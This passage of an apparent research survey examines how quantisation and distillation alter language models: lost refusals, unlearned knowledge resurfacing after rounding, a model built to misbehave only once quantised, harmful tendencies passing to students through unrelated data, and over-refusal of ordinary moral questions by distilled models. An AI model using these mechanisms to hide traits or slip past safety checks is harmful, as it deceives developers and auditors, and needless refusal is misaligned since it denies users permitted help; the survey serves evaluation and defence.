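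These shifts could come from the particular rounding errors or from any equally large disturbance of the weights. To find out which, Kaya built artificial versions of the two models that had shifted. The 4-bit copy is W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding errors. In three versions, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and in another three, replaced them with random noise of the same size. In others, Kaya reversed the real errors (W − E), halved them or doubled them. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in points.

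| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | Llama-3.2-3B, adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six shuffled or random versions, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Real errors halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real errors doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Behaviour shifted almost in proportion to the real rounding errors, while shuffled and random versions of the errors produced shifts that averaged close to zero. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding errors, not on a general tendency of the model.

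The averages are near zero, but individual versions vary widely. Versions of the Llama model shifted by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and its three shuffled versions all became less compliant, by 4.8 points on average. With only six versions per model, this gives only a rough estimate of the effect of a typical disturbance. Still, the spread may explain why audits disagree, because each quantised copy has its own set of errors and two copies of one model can shift in different directions.

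Results from other 4-bit formats support this explanation. An AWQ copy reproduced the Qwen shift (+4.8 points) but not the Llama one (+1.0). Q4_K_M copies showed no significant shift in either model, consistent with Kadadekar's results for that format. Kaya found no measurement that predicts which copies will shift. Halving the errors in the Llama model barely changed the probability it gave to reference text but made it 5.8 points less compliant, so a perplexity check would probably miss the change.

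Measuring a model's activations has not been a reliable substitute for testing whether it still refuses. Refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, which researchers can compare before and after quantisation. Kadadekar found this direction almost unchanged even in copies that had largely stopped refusing. In Kaya's models, the 4-bit copies shifted along it as expected, but so did copies whose behaviour stayed the same.

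*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) measures signs that a model recognises danger before it writes its first token, in six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The method could show whether a copy that answers a harmful request no longer recognises the request as harmful or recognises it and answers anyway, which the reply alone does not reveal.

The wording of refusals was a better guide in Kadadekar's audit. Copies that refused less often also began their refusals in more varied ways. A score based on four features of refusal wording flagged all ten of the most worrying copies, including one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 copies as low risk. Kadadekar tuned the score on those same 45 copies, so it would need recalibrating for use on others.

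Testing only the original can also miss deliberate abuse. Kaya notes that a model can be built to misbehave only after someone quantises it.

### Rounding the KV cache

Refusals can also disappear when the weights stay at full precision. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (June 2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded only the KV cache, a practice they call "a production default" in software for serving models. They tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts from five test sets. Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance.

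With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on 520 harmful requests, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%, but its perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at six bits, so an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.8% at four bits. Gemma-2-9B largely kept its refusals at three bits but lost 91.8% of them at two.

This measure counts lost refusals and ignores new ones, so random flips alone would push it above zero. Random flips are unlikely to explain the largest losses, since Qwen lost only 0.2% of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit integer cache. But eight bits are not always enough to preserve refusals, as the same model lost 7.1% and 30.3% of them with two 8-bit floating-point formats in vLLM, a widely used serving program.

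Evidence from longer conversations is more limited. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen lost 75% of its refusals and Mistral lost none, but the test had only 12 scenarios. The measured effect also depends on how refusals are detected. Abbas and colleagues cite work by Kang Chen and others (2026) on Qwen2.5-3B, in which cache compression reduced the refusals found by keywords but not those found by a classifier.

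Xu and colleagues trace the lost refusals to shared scales. A few channels, or positions in the cached vectors, hold much larger values than the rest, so a scale shared by all channels rounds the small values badly, as it does with weights. If the information behind refusals lies in the channels with small values, rounding destroys it while leaving most other text intact. To test this, they give each channel its own scale at the layer where rounding does the most damage and measure how many refusals return.

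This result is used to choose the repair, which needs no retraining. In Qwen, keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits cut the loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and made the cache 7% larger. In Gemma, using separate scales for groups of 64 channels cut the loss from 91.8% to 2.7%. The loss in Mistral fell less, from 15.2% to 7.3%.

### Forgotten knowledge that returns

Some safeguards remove knowledge. In unlearning, developers train a finished model further so that it stops reproducing certain material, such as private data or a copyrighted book. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83%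 after 4-bit rounding.

The knowledge returns because rounding erases the edits that unlearning made. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. On a 4-bit grid with steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.30, so the edit is lost. *QUAIL* (2026) describes the two weights as falling into the same "bucket". If this happens to most weights, the 4-bit copy of the unlearned model is almost identical to a 4-bit copy of the model before unlearning. On the matching 8-bit grid, with steps of about 0.0055, the same two values round to roughly 0.309 and 0.331, which preserves the edit. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes the difference between formats to the step size, which is about 16 times larger at four bits than at eight.

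Developers keep the edits small to preserve the model's other abilities, so testing those abilities will not reveal the problem. *DurableUn* (2026) compared seven unlearning methods and found that the one that best removed the targeted material at full precision was the most fragile at four bits. Accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep hardly changed.

One remedy is to make fewer but larger edits. Zhang and colleagues trained only the parts of the model most closely linked to the unwanted material, with larger steps, but found that the results depended heavily on the settings. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) proposes a minimum size for each edit so that it survives rounding. The low-rank method instead puts the edits into a small set of added weights.

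*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports an unlearning method whose effects largely survive 4-bit rounding. Four scores measured how much of the unwanted material the model remembered, and the largest rise after rounding was from 19.4 to 28.8. A 4-bit copy of a model retrained without that material scored 35.4 on the same measure, so the unlearned model remembered no more than one would expect from a model that had never seen the material.

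### Preserving and repairing refusals

Ordinary quantisation methods try to reproduce the original's outputs in general and give no special weight to refusals. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second aim. Before rounding, they adjust the model to minimise

loss = D(chat model) − 0.75 × D(base model)

Each D is a KL divergence from the quantised copy. The chat model is the original that users would normally run, and the base model is the version before chat and safety training. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. Minimising the loss keeps the copy close to the chat model and pushes it away from the base model.

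A Llama-3.1-8B copy made this way with four-bit weights and activations scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The original scored 62.6%, and a copy made with the best competing method scored 57.5%. For Qwen2-7B, the method beat that competitor by only 0.3 points. These scores measure whether a model picks the safe answer from a list, so they don't show that it would refuse a harmful request.

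Chen and colleagues repair the copy after quantisation. They build training examples from the original's answers, train the copy to prefer safe answers, and change only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this restores safety to about the original's level with little loss of usefulness. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes moving the quantised weights back towards combinations associated with safe behaviour.

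Wee and colleagues object that repairing a model after quantisation requires extra, specially selected data, whereas their own method can use ordinary calibration text. However, their method also needs the base model, which developers do not always release.

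## Where a distilled student departs from its teacher, and what it picks up unasked

A distilled student, unlike a quantised copy, learns its behaviour from a sample of what its teacher does. It can miss abilities that the sample doesn't cover and acquire tendencies that nobody meant to pass on.

### Learning the task without copying the teacher

A student may fail to match its teacher because it is too small to compute everything the teacher computes, or because it has too few training examples to determine how it should behave on other inputs. Training, which adjusts the weights in small steps, may also end at a poor solution even though a better one exists.

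Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tested these explanations on image classifiers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). They separated fidelity from accuracy, and later studies of distillation use their measures. The main one is top-choice agreement, the share of inputs for which teacher and student give the same answer, right or wrong.

Two accurate networks agree on most images even if neither copied the other, so high agreement doesn't prove copying. If a teacher labels 95% of images correctly, its agreement with any other network is within 5 percentage points of that network's accuracy. Whether or not it was distilled from the teacher, a network that scores 75% agrees with the teacher on at least 70% of images, and one that scores 55% agrees on at most 60%.

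Stanton and colleagues therefore added a control. They trained a second teacher independently, distilled a student from it in the same way, and measured how often this control student agreed with the first teacher. Only agreement above that level is a sign of copying. The control student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the teacher's own student did, which means that much of the agreement came from both networks having learned the task.

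A student can copy its teacher closely when the task is easy. A small network for recognising handwritten characters agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images, given enough training examples. When a larger network, ResNet-56, was trained to sort photographs into 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest training set. Teacher and student had the same architecture, so limited capacity cannot be the main cause. More varied training images helped only a little. When the teacher was a group of five networks with averaged predictions, the best training method reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for a simple one.

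The remaining explanation is the training process itself, which did not find a perfect solution even though the teacher's own weights were one. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with a teacher of the same design on only 79% of the student's training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised this to 83%. The researchers then started students at points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started up to a quarter of the way to the teacher's weights still settled on a different solution, while those that started at least 37.5% of the way matched the teacher almost perfectly.

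Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity in a text-classification task, but today's language-model students usually start from a pretrained model, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

### Does a closer copy make a better student?

In the ResNet-56 experiment, adding training images made the student agree more with its teacher but lowered its accuracy. With few images, the student had outperformed its teacher, which is possible only if it failed to copy some of the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was a more accurate group of three networks, adding images increased agreement and slightly increased accuracy.

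Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found that language models that agreed more with their teachers did not perform better. They distilled Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and compared each student's performance with how often it agreed with its teacher. On six sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlation was always negative, from −0.09 to −0.63, and was statistically significant on two. On eight tests of common sense, no correlation was significant. Students whose written reasoning overlapped more with the teacher's wording also did no better.

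"Performance" in these figures probably means the improvement from distillation, because the paper reports a correlation of −0.66 between performance and student size in mathematics. Larger models do not normally score worse, but they have less room to improve.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. Their students had the same design as the teacher but trained on only part of its data. They compared each student with a network trained on the correct labels instead of the teacher's probabilities. The more distillation raised agreement with the teacher, the more it raised accuracy. On the same 100 photograph categories, distillation raised accuracy by 25.5 points, from 35.4%, with a tenth of the data, and by 2.1 points, from 74.4%, with all of it.

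The image results are compatible if copying helps only when the teacher has learned something that the student can't learn from its own data. A student with a tenth of the data would then learn more by copying more closely, while a student with the same data and design would gain little and pick up the teacher's mistakes. This doesn't explain why Ramesh and colleagues found no benefit, since their teachers were larger than their students. For now, developers have to measure a student's quality and its resemblance to its teacher separately.

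### Loss outside the main score

Wang, who wants developers to check the abilities that matter for a student's intended use, gives a general formula for a loss that the main score misses. For a capability c, it is

Δ(c) = the average, over inputs x in D, of d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x))

T is the teacher and S is the student. D is a set of inputs on which the capability matters, φ is some observable feature of a model's response, and d measures how much that feature differs between the two models.

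Suppose the capability is declining to answer a question when the document doesn't contain the necessary fact. D could be 100 such questions, φ could record whether the model declines, and d could be 1 if the two models differ and 0 if they don't. If the teacher declines 80 questions and the student declines only 30, all of them among those 80, the loss is 0.50. A benchmark in which the document always contains the answer would not reveal this loss.

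The formula treats every difference alike, including improvements. A student that declined 80 questions when its teacher declined only 30 of them would also have a loss of 0.50. Wang accepts this and asks developers to say which differences are harmful, which are harmless and which are deliberate corrections. Developers would record these judgements in a "Distillation Loss Statement", along with the student's intended use, the tests, and any relevant unmeasured losses.

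Wang argues that distillation constrains only the outputs that training or testing covers. Much of the evidence comes from studies of single properties. For example, researchers tested distilled code models by rewriting programs without changing what the programs do, and found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores did not reveal. Wang's argument allows for an unmeasured property to vanish, change or survive intact, and experiments have found examples of each.

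### Effort, bias and self-correction

Benchmarks rarely measure how a model divides its effort between easy and hard problems. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and six of its students. They correlated the logarithm of each model's reasoning length with the logarithm of the time people took on the same problems.

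The average correlation between a problem's difficulty for people and the model's effort was 0.64 for the teacher and 0.34 for the students. It was 0.53 for the students' instruction-tuned counterparts, which stood in for the students before distillation. Average accuracy was 85.7% for the counterparts and 90.0% for the students, so distillation improved the answers but weakened the correlation.

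Part of the difference may come from the measurement, which counted only the separate reasoning text for students but the whole response for their counterparts. Human response times are also not an obvious standard for a language model. Comparing the students' effort on each problem with DeepSeek-R1's is a more direct test of fidelity. The correlation was 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for their counterparts, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The students wrote about as much as their teacher overall, but there is no sign that they learned which problems to write more on.

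The students must have shifted effort between individual problems as well as lengthening their responses. Hu and colleagues propose that a student multiplies its earlier response length by about 2.44, however hard the problem. That alone cannot explain the lower correlation, because it would add the same constant to the logarithm of every length and leave the correlation at 0.53. The multiplier comes from average numbers of tokens per correct answer, which don't show shifts between problems.

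Distillation can also change bias and privacy in opposite directions. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared distilled reasoning models with matched instruction-tuned models:

| Behaviour | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions that encourage bias in general | 1.8% | 8.8% |
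| Private details revealed on direct request | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Private details revealed after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Private details revealed after examples of revealing | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Ordinary moral questions declined | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Questions about events after the training data ended, declined | 24.5% | 8.2% |

The distilled models refused to answer far more moral questions that they should have answered, and far fewer questions about events they could not know about. A single refusal rate would not show either change. The comparison is with instruction-tuned models, not with the teachers, so it cannot show whether the stereotyping came from a teacher or arose during training.

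Distillation makes some students worse at the task they are being taught. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, deliberately produced extreme cases by training teachers to be "undistillable". Such a teacher performs as well as before, but its outputs are as unlike a small model's as possible, which could stop competitors from copying it. After this training, one 8-billion-weight Qwen teacher's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 62.5% to 65.1%. Distillation from this teacher lowered a 1.7-billion-weight student's score from 52.6% to 21.5%.

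The failed students stated false facts with confidence, repeated phrases, and abandoned correct answers. A student would reach the right result, write something like "Wait, let me verify", and switch to a wrong one. When the teachers continued from the same partial answers, they kept the right result 89% to 95% of the time. The students' switching resembles the overthinking in 3-bit copies of reasoning models, although the cause is different. Because the teachers had been altered to produce bad students, these results are examples of how distillation can fail and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

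Ordinary distillation did not always help the small Qwen student either. Three standard methods lowered its mathematics score from 52.6% to between 46.0% and 50.2%, but raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 29.7% to about 45%. Bad guidance from the teacher may partly explain the drop. When the unaltered 8-billion-weight teacher rated the student's attempts, it scored a wrong attempt above a right one on 36% of the easier mathematics problems and 60% of a set of graduate-level questions.

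Zhan and colleagues also reversed their method, training the teacher to give outputs more like a small model's before distillation. The Qwen student then scored 61.5% in mathematics. This fix requires access to the teacher's weights and training the teacher further.

### Whether confidence carries over

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This matters when software or people use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. A student could learn its teacher's confidence without matching its accuracy. If the teacher is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, a student that copies the confidence but is right only 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

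Stanton and colleagues found that when the teacher was a group of image classifiers, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated. Those students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which a language model trained only on written answers is not given. Wang cites studies in which calibration did not carry over automatically. None of the language-model experiments described above tested whether a student's confidence matched its accuracy as well as its teacher's did. The fall in declined questions about unknown events may point to worse calibration, but declining to answer is not the same as reporting low confidence.

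*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that in tasks with many steps, good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task, because errors at different steps are related. Suppose each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time. If the steps always fail together, the task succeeds 90% of the time, but if they fail independently, it succeeds only 81% of the time. A student could therefore match its teacher's calibration at every step and still misjudge its chance of completing the whole task, if its errors cluster differently from the teacher's.

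### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can pick up traits from its teacher even when the training data seem unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in *Nature* in April 2026. For example, a teacher with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists develops the same preference. Misaligned behaviour can pass to a student in the same way. The effect is reliable mainly when teacher and student come from the same base model, according to a summary by Tang and Yen (2026) in *Imprinting*.

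A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from adding a small change δ to them. For small changes, a model's output on a given input shifts by roughly J × δ, where the matrix J describes how sensitive that output is to each weight. One training step that moves the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

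v = η × Jᵀ × J × δ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

v · δ = η × |Jδ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the input, the step moves the student in the teacher's general direction or has no overlap with it.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the teacher's change is (1, 2). The numbers the model outputs depend on the sum of the weights, and its preference for owls depends on the second weight alone. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by (3η, 3η), where η is the learning rate. The second weight rises, so the preference for owls does too, even though the training data contained only numbers. This is not guaranteed for every trait, because a step can have a positive overlap with the teacher's change overall and still move one particular weight the wrong way.

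If the student starts from a different model, its weights play different roles, so the teacher's change would not produce the same behaviour in it. The argument also fails when the teacher's weights change a lot. Stanton and colleagues gave a student the same random starting weights as its teacher, and agreement between the two stayed at about 77%. Their teacher had moved far from those weights by the end of training, whereas a teacher that has only acquired a new preference remains close to its base model.

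Schrodi and others (2026), cited by Tang and Yen, later traced subliminal learning to a small number of tokens. They compared two versions of a teacher with different traits. Given the same preceding text, the two versions usually choose the same next token. The tokens where they differ are called divergence tokens, and leaving these out of training largely stopped traits from passing to the student through lists of numbers.

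### Correct science answers that carry a tendency

Number lists are an unusual kind of training data. In October 2026, Tang and Yen reported a similar effect, which they call imprinting, in ordinary distillation, where a teacher answers questions correctly and the student comes from another model family.

Researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on the same 22 short scenarios. In each scenario, the narrator must choose between pursuing a goal and avoiding harm. One version learned to continue each scenario with the harmful choice, and the other with the cautious one.

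The researchers measured the result with ManagerBench, a test in which a model acts as a manager and must choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The original model avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. Neither version differed significantly from the original in general knowledge, instruction following or compliance with harmful requests, so a developer who checked only those properties would not have noticed the change.

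Both teachers and the unmodified model then answered science and technical questions drawn from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept a question only if all three had answered it correctly at least once, so all students trained on correct answers to the same questions. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B belongs to the teacher's family but is a different base model, and the other two come from other companies. All three improved on questions like those in training, and all three were more willing to accept harm after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than after learning from the harm-avoiding one.

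The gap was 27.7 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 23.5 points in Granite, and smaller in Ministral. Students of the two teachers did not differ significantly in accuracy on held-out science questions in Qwen2.5-7B (56.0% and 57.9%) or Granite (64.2% and 64.1%).

The students of the harm-avoiding teacher picked up a particular way of weighing goals against harm rather than a general attitude to safety. They became less willing to pursue their objective even in control scenarios where only property was at risk, and the two tests of compliance with harmful requests showed no consistent difference between students of different teachers.

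### Masking, rewriting and scoring

Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens in the science answers to find where the tendency was hidden. About 2% of tokens qualified, and most were ordinary words or formatting, so someone reading the answers would be unlikely to notice anything. For example, the word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers but never in the other teacher's.

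They then trained new students that did not learn from those tokens. As a control, they trained other students that left out the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each student avoided harm.

| Student | Tokens left out | Taught by harm-avoiding teacher | Taught by harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
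| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Masking the few divergence tokens reduced the gap by 59% in Granite and 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no significant loss of accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the reduction came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher. The student of the harm-accepting teacher barely changed, so masking would not have protected a developer who had unknowingly chosen that teacher. Masking also requires a second version of the teacher for comparison, which such a developer may not have.

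Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the tendency either. Before distillation, Tang and Yen had each of the three student models paraphrase the teachers' answers, then trained every student on every set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. After Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the answers, about two-thirds of the words at divergence positions were still divergence tokens.

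The paraphrasing model also affected the student's behaviour. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the unmodified teacher's answers lowered its harm avoidance by 14.5 points when Ministral had paraphrased them, but raised it by 18.6 points when Granite had. That 33-point difference is larger than the original gap between students of the two altered teachers. Passing training data through another model may therefore replace one unknown influence with another.

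On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, also passed on the tendency. The gap was 7.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 in Granite. These students were not trained on any text written by the teacher, so the tendency must have passed through the scores. The gaps are smaller than the earlier ones, but the training questions also differed, so the comparison does not prove that on-policy distillation is safer.

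Tang and Yen got weaker results when they repeated the experiment with two versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as teachers. Ministral students showed the same order with smaller differences, Qwen2.5-7B students followed it only in part, and Granite students hardly differed. The Mistral teachers were 26.8 points apart in harm avoidance and the Qwen teachers 31.4, so the smaller gap is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tang and Yen did not identify the cause.

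The significance tests in this study compare students across many scenarios, so they show that two particular students differ, but not how much the gap would vary if someone repeated the training. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the differences ran in a consistent direction across the Qwen teachers' students and the nine rewriting experiments. It is harder to judge how often imprinting matters in practice, since the researchers deliberately gave their teachers opposite tendencies. Two ordinary teachers may differ less on any one trait, or differ on traits nobody has thought to test.

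### Repairing a student after distillation

Developers often give a model further safety training after distillation, which could remove an unwanted tendency. Tang and Yen tested three kinds of training on students of both the unmodified Qwen teacher and the harm-accepting one.

Supervised training on example answers cut harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students, lowered accuracy on held-out science questions by 13 to 27 points, and sharply increased compliance with harmful requests. Preference training, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair, was more effective. A general version used a public safety dataset, and a targeted version used pairs modelled on ManagerBench.

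| Student | Teacher | Harm avoidance before repair | After general preference training | After targeted preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 45.6% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unmodified | 44.7% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

General preference training raised harm avoidance in every student but did not remove the teacher's influence. The gap between the two Qwen2.5-7B students narrowed only from 14.6 to 12.8 points, while the gap between the Granite students narrowed from 16.6 to 7.0. If the aim is only to raise harm avoidance, the repair worked for the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher, which avoided harm much more often than the unmodified teacher's student had before this training. But it also pursued its objective less often when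 no person was at risk, in 75.4% of control scenarios, down from 92.7%.

Testing only refusals would make this repair look more effective than it was. In the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher, general preference training cut compliance on one set of harmful requests from 42% to 23%, but the repaired student still avoided harm less often than an unrepaired student of the unmodified teacher.

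The tendency can also affect how a model uses tools. In another test, the usual way of completing a task kept failing, and the model could switch to a harmful tool. When the tool's name made the harm obvious, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than students of the harm-avoiding one. When the name sounded harmless, the results were less consistent.

Changing the training data avoids some of these difficulties. When Tang and Yen replaced the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's, the students' harm avoidance rose and their accuracy on held-out questions did not change significantly. This approach requires the developer to have a teacher they have reason to trust and to test for the relevant tendency before distillation begins.

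## Comparing benchmark scores, and the statistics this needs

If a compressed model scores half a point lower than its original on a benchmark, the difference could be a real loss or chance. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which, and published comparisons often give nothing else.

### The case that 8-bit copies lose nothing

*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) is one of the largest comparisons of this kind. It reports more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and of copies in three formats. Its main measure is recovery, the copy's score as a percentage of the original's. The table gives recovery on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six hard benchmarks.

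| Format | 8 billion weights | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 weights and activations | 101.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 8-bit integer weights and activations | 101.5% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.9% |

The researchers call FP8 "effectively lossless across all model scales". On programming tests, 8-bit copies kept 99.9% of the original's score and 4-bit copies kept 98.9%. Distilled reasoning models kept about as much of their scores, except for the smallest ones at four bits. The lowest figure was 93.5%, for a 4-bit copy of a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights.

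The results depend on careful quantisation. In the study by Lee and colleagues, an 8-bit integer copy of the 405-billion-weight model scored 10 points below the FP8 copy on the same six benchmarks. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.7 points with better settings, so their findings apply to well-made copies and may not apply to every copy a user might download. They did not test a quantised KV cache or tasks in several languages. All five work at Red Hat AI, which publishes quantised models.

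Two results in the study suggest that benchmark scores don't fully measure how the copies differ from the original. With greedy decoding, the copies' answers to open-ended prompts shared only about 60% to 70% of their words with the original's, by a standard overlap measure, although their meaning was usually close. Both 8-bit copies of the smallest model also scored higher than the original. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model, so the 1.5% gain is probably noise, and a 1.5% loss, reported as a recovery of 98.5%, could be noise too.

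### What changes when nothing is compressed

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues measured this noise directly in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026). They ran the uncompressed Llama 3.1 chat model with 8 billion weights on the 25,282 questions in the same six benchmarks, always with greedy decoding. Then they ran the same uncompressed model again, either repeating the same command or changing only the hardware or software.

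| What changed | Flip rate | Net change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| One chip instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 |
| Nvidia A100 chips instead of H100s | 2.73% | +0.14 |
| A different program for running the model | 2.76% | +0.08 |

The noise floor in this experiment is therefore a flip rate of 1.3% to 2.8%. These flips come from the same rounding when numbers are added that produced 80 different texts about Richard Feynman.

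An average noise floor can be misleading, because noise differs greatly between tasks. When the researchers repeated the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, a set of competition problems for which the model writes out its working. The flip rate on MATH was 6.6%, while four of the other five benchmarks had no flips. Small benchmarks also have noisier scores. On the A100 chips, the model gained 0.53 points, or four questions, on a benchmark of 756 reasoning puzzles. Scores for reasoning models vary even more. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and others (2025) in which accuracy differed by up to 9% between set-ups that should have been equivalent.

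### Testing for a loss

Kübler and colleagues then ran the same model with its KV cache and attention calculations in FP8, leaving the weights at 16 bits. Every question falls into one of four groups:

| | 8-bit cache right | 8-bit cache wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| **Original wrong** | 1,042 | 13,512 |

The original scored (9,487 + 1,241) / 25,282, or 42.43%. With the 8-bit cache, the model scored (9,487 + 1,042) / 25,282, or 41.65%. The 9,487 questions that both got right cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference depends only on the flips:

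(1,241 − 1,042) / 25,282 = 0.79 points

If the 8-bit cache did no harm to accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The number of losses would then behave like the number of heads in 2,283 tosses of a fair coin. For b losses and c gains, with n = b + c, the probability of at least b losses by chance is

p = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over k from b to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of n. On average, 2,283 tosses give 1,141.5 heads, with a standard deviation of √2,283 / 2, or 23.9. The 1,241 losses are 4.2 standard deviations above that average, and p is about 0.00002. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, so the 8-bit cache did make the model slightly worse.

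This is a version of the test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, made one-sided so that it detects only losses. It is much more sensitive than treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. That would give the difference a standard error of 0.44 points, making a drop of 0.79 points a borderline result. Matching the answers question by question reduces the standard error to 0.19 points.

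The flip rate alone would not have revealed the loss of accuracy. An FP8 copy of the same model, with 8-bit weights and activations, had a flip rate of 8.71%, close to the 9.03% for the 8-bit cache. But its flips were 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains (p = 0.60), so the test found no sign that this copy was less accurate than the original.

For large samples, the number of standard errors by which a drop differs from zero is roughly

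z = drop × √(number of questions / flip rate)

A loss of a given size is harder to detect when the flip rate is higher. If the 8-bit cache had flipped four times as many answers, the drop of 0.79 points would have been only 2.1 standard errors from zero. Calculating how many questions are needed to detect a given loss therefore requires an estimate of the flip rate.

Pooling all the questions can hide a loss that affects only one task. Kübler and colleagues therefore add two tests. One takes the task with the largest loss relative to its noise and simulates how often chance would produce a loss that large in any task. The other, Fisher's method, combines the p-values from each task. They flag a model if the pooled test or either of these two gives a p-value below 5%.

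This rule flags copies easily. It flags one with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, mainly because of 17 losses and 4 gains on one science benchmark, even though the pooled p-value is 0.21 and the copy had the lowest flip rate of any compressed version of that model. With three tests for each of 13 compressed versions, at least one false alarm would not be surprising.

The rule also flagged all three 4-bit copies. The 4-bit copy of the 8-billion-weight model lost 1.7 points and a copy of Mistral Small lost 0.9. Red Hat made these copies, and Kurtić and colleagues had described the same 4-bit format as competitive with 8-bit formats. The two papers don't really contradict each other, because a loss can be statistically significant and still small enough to accept.

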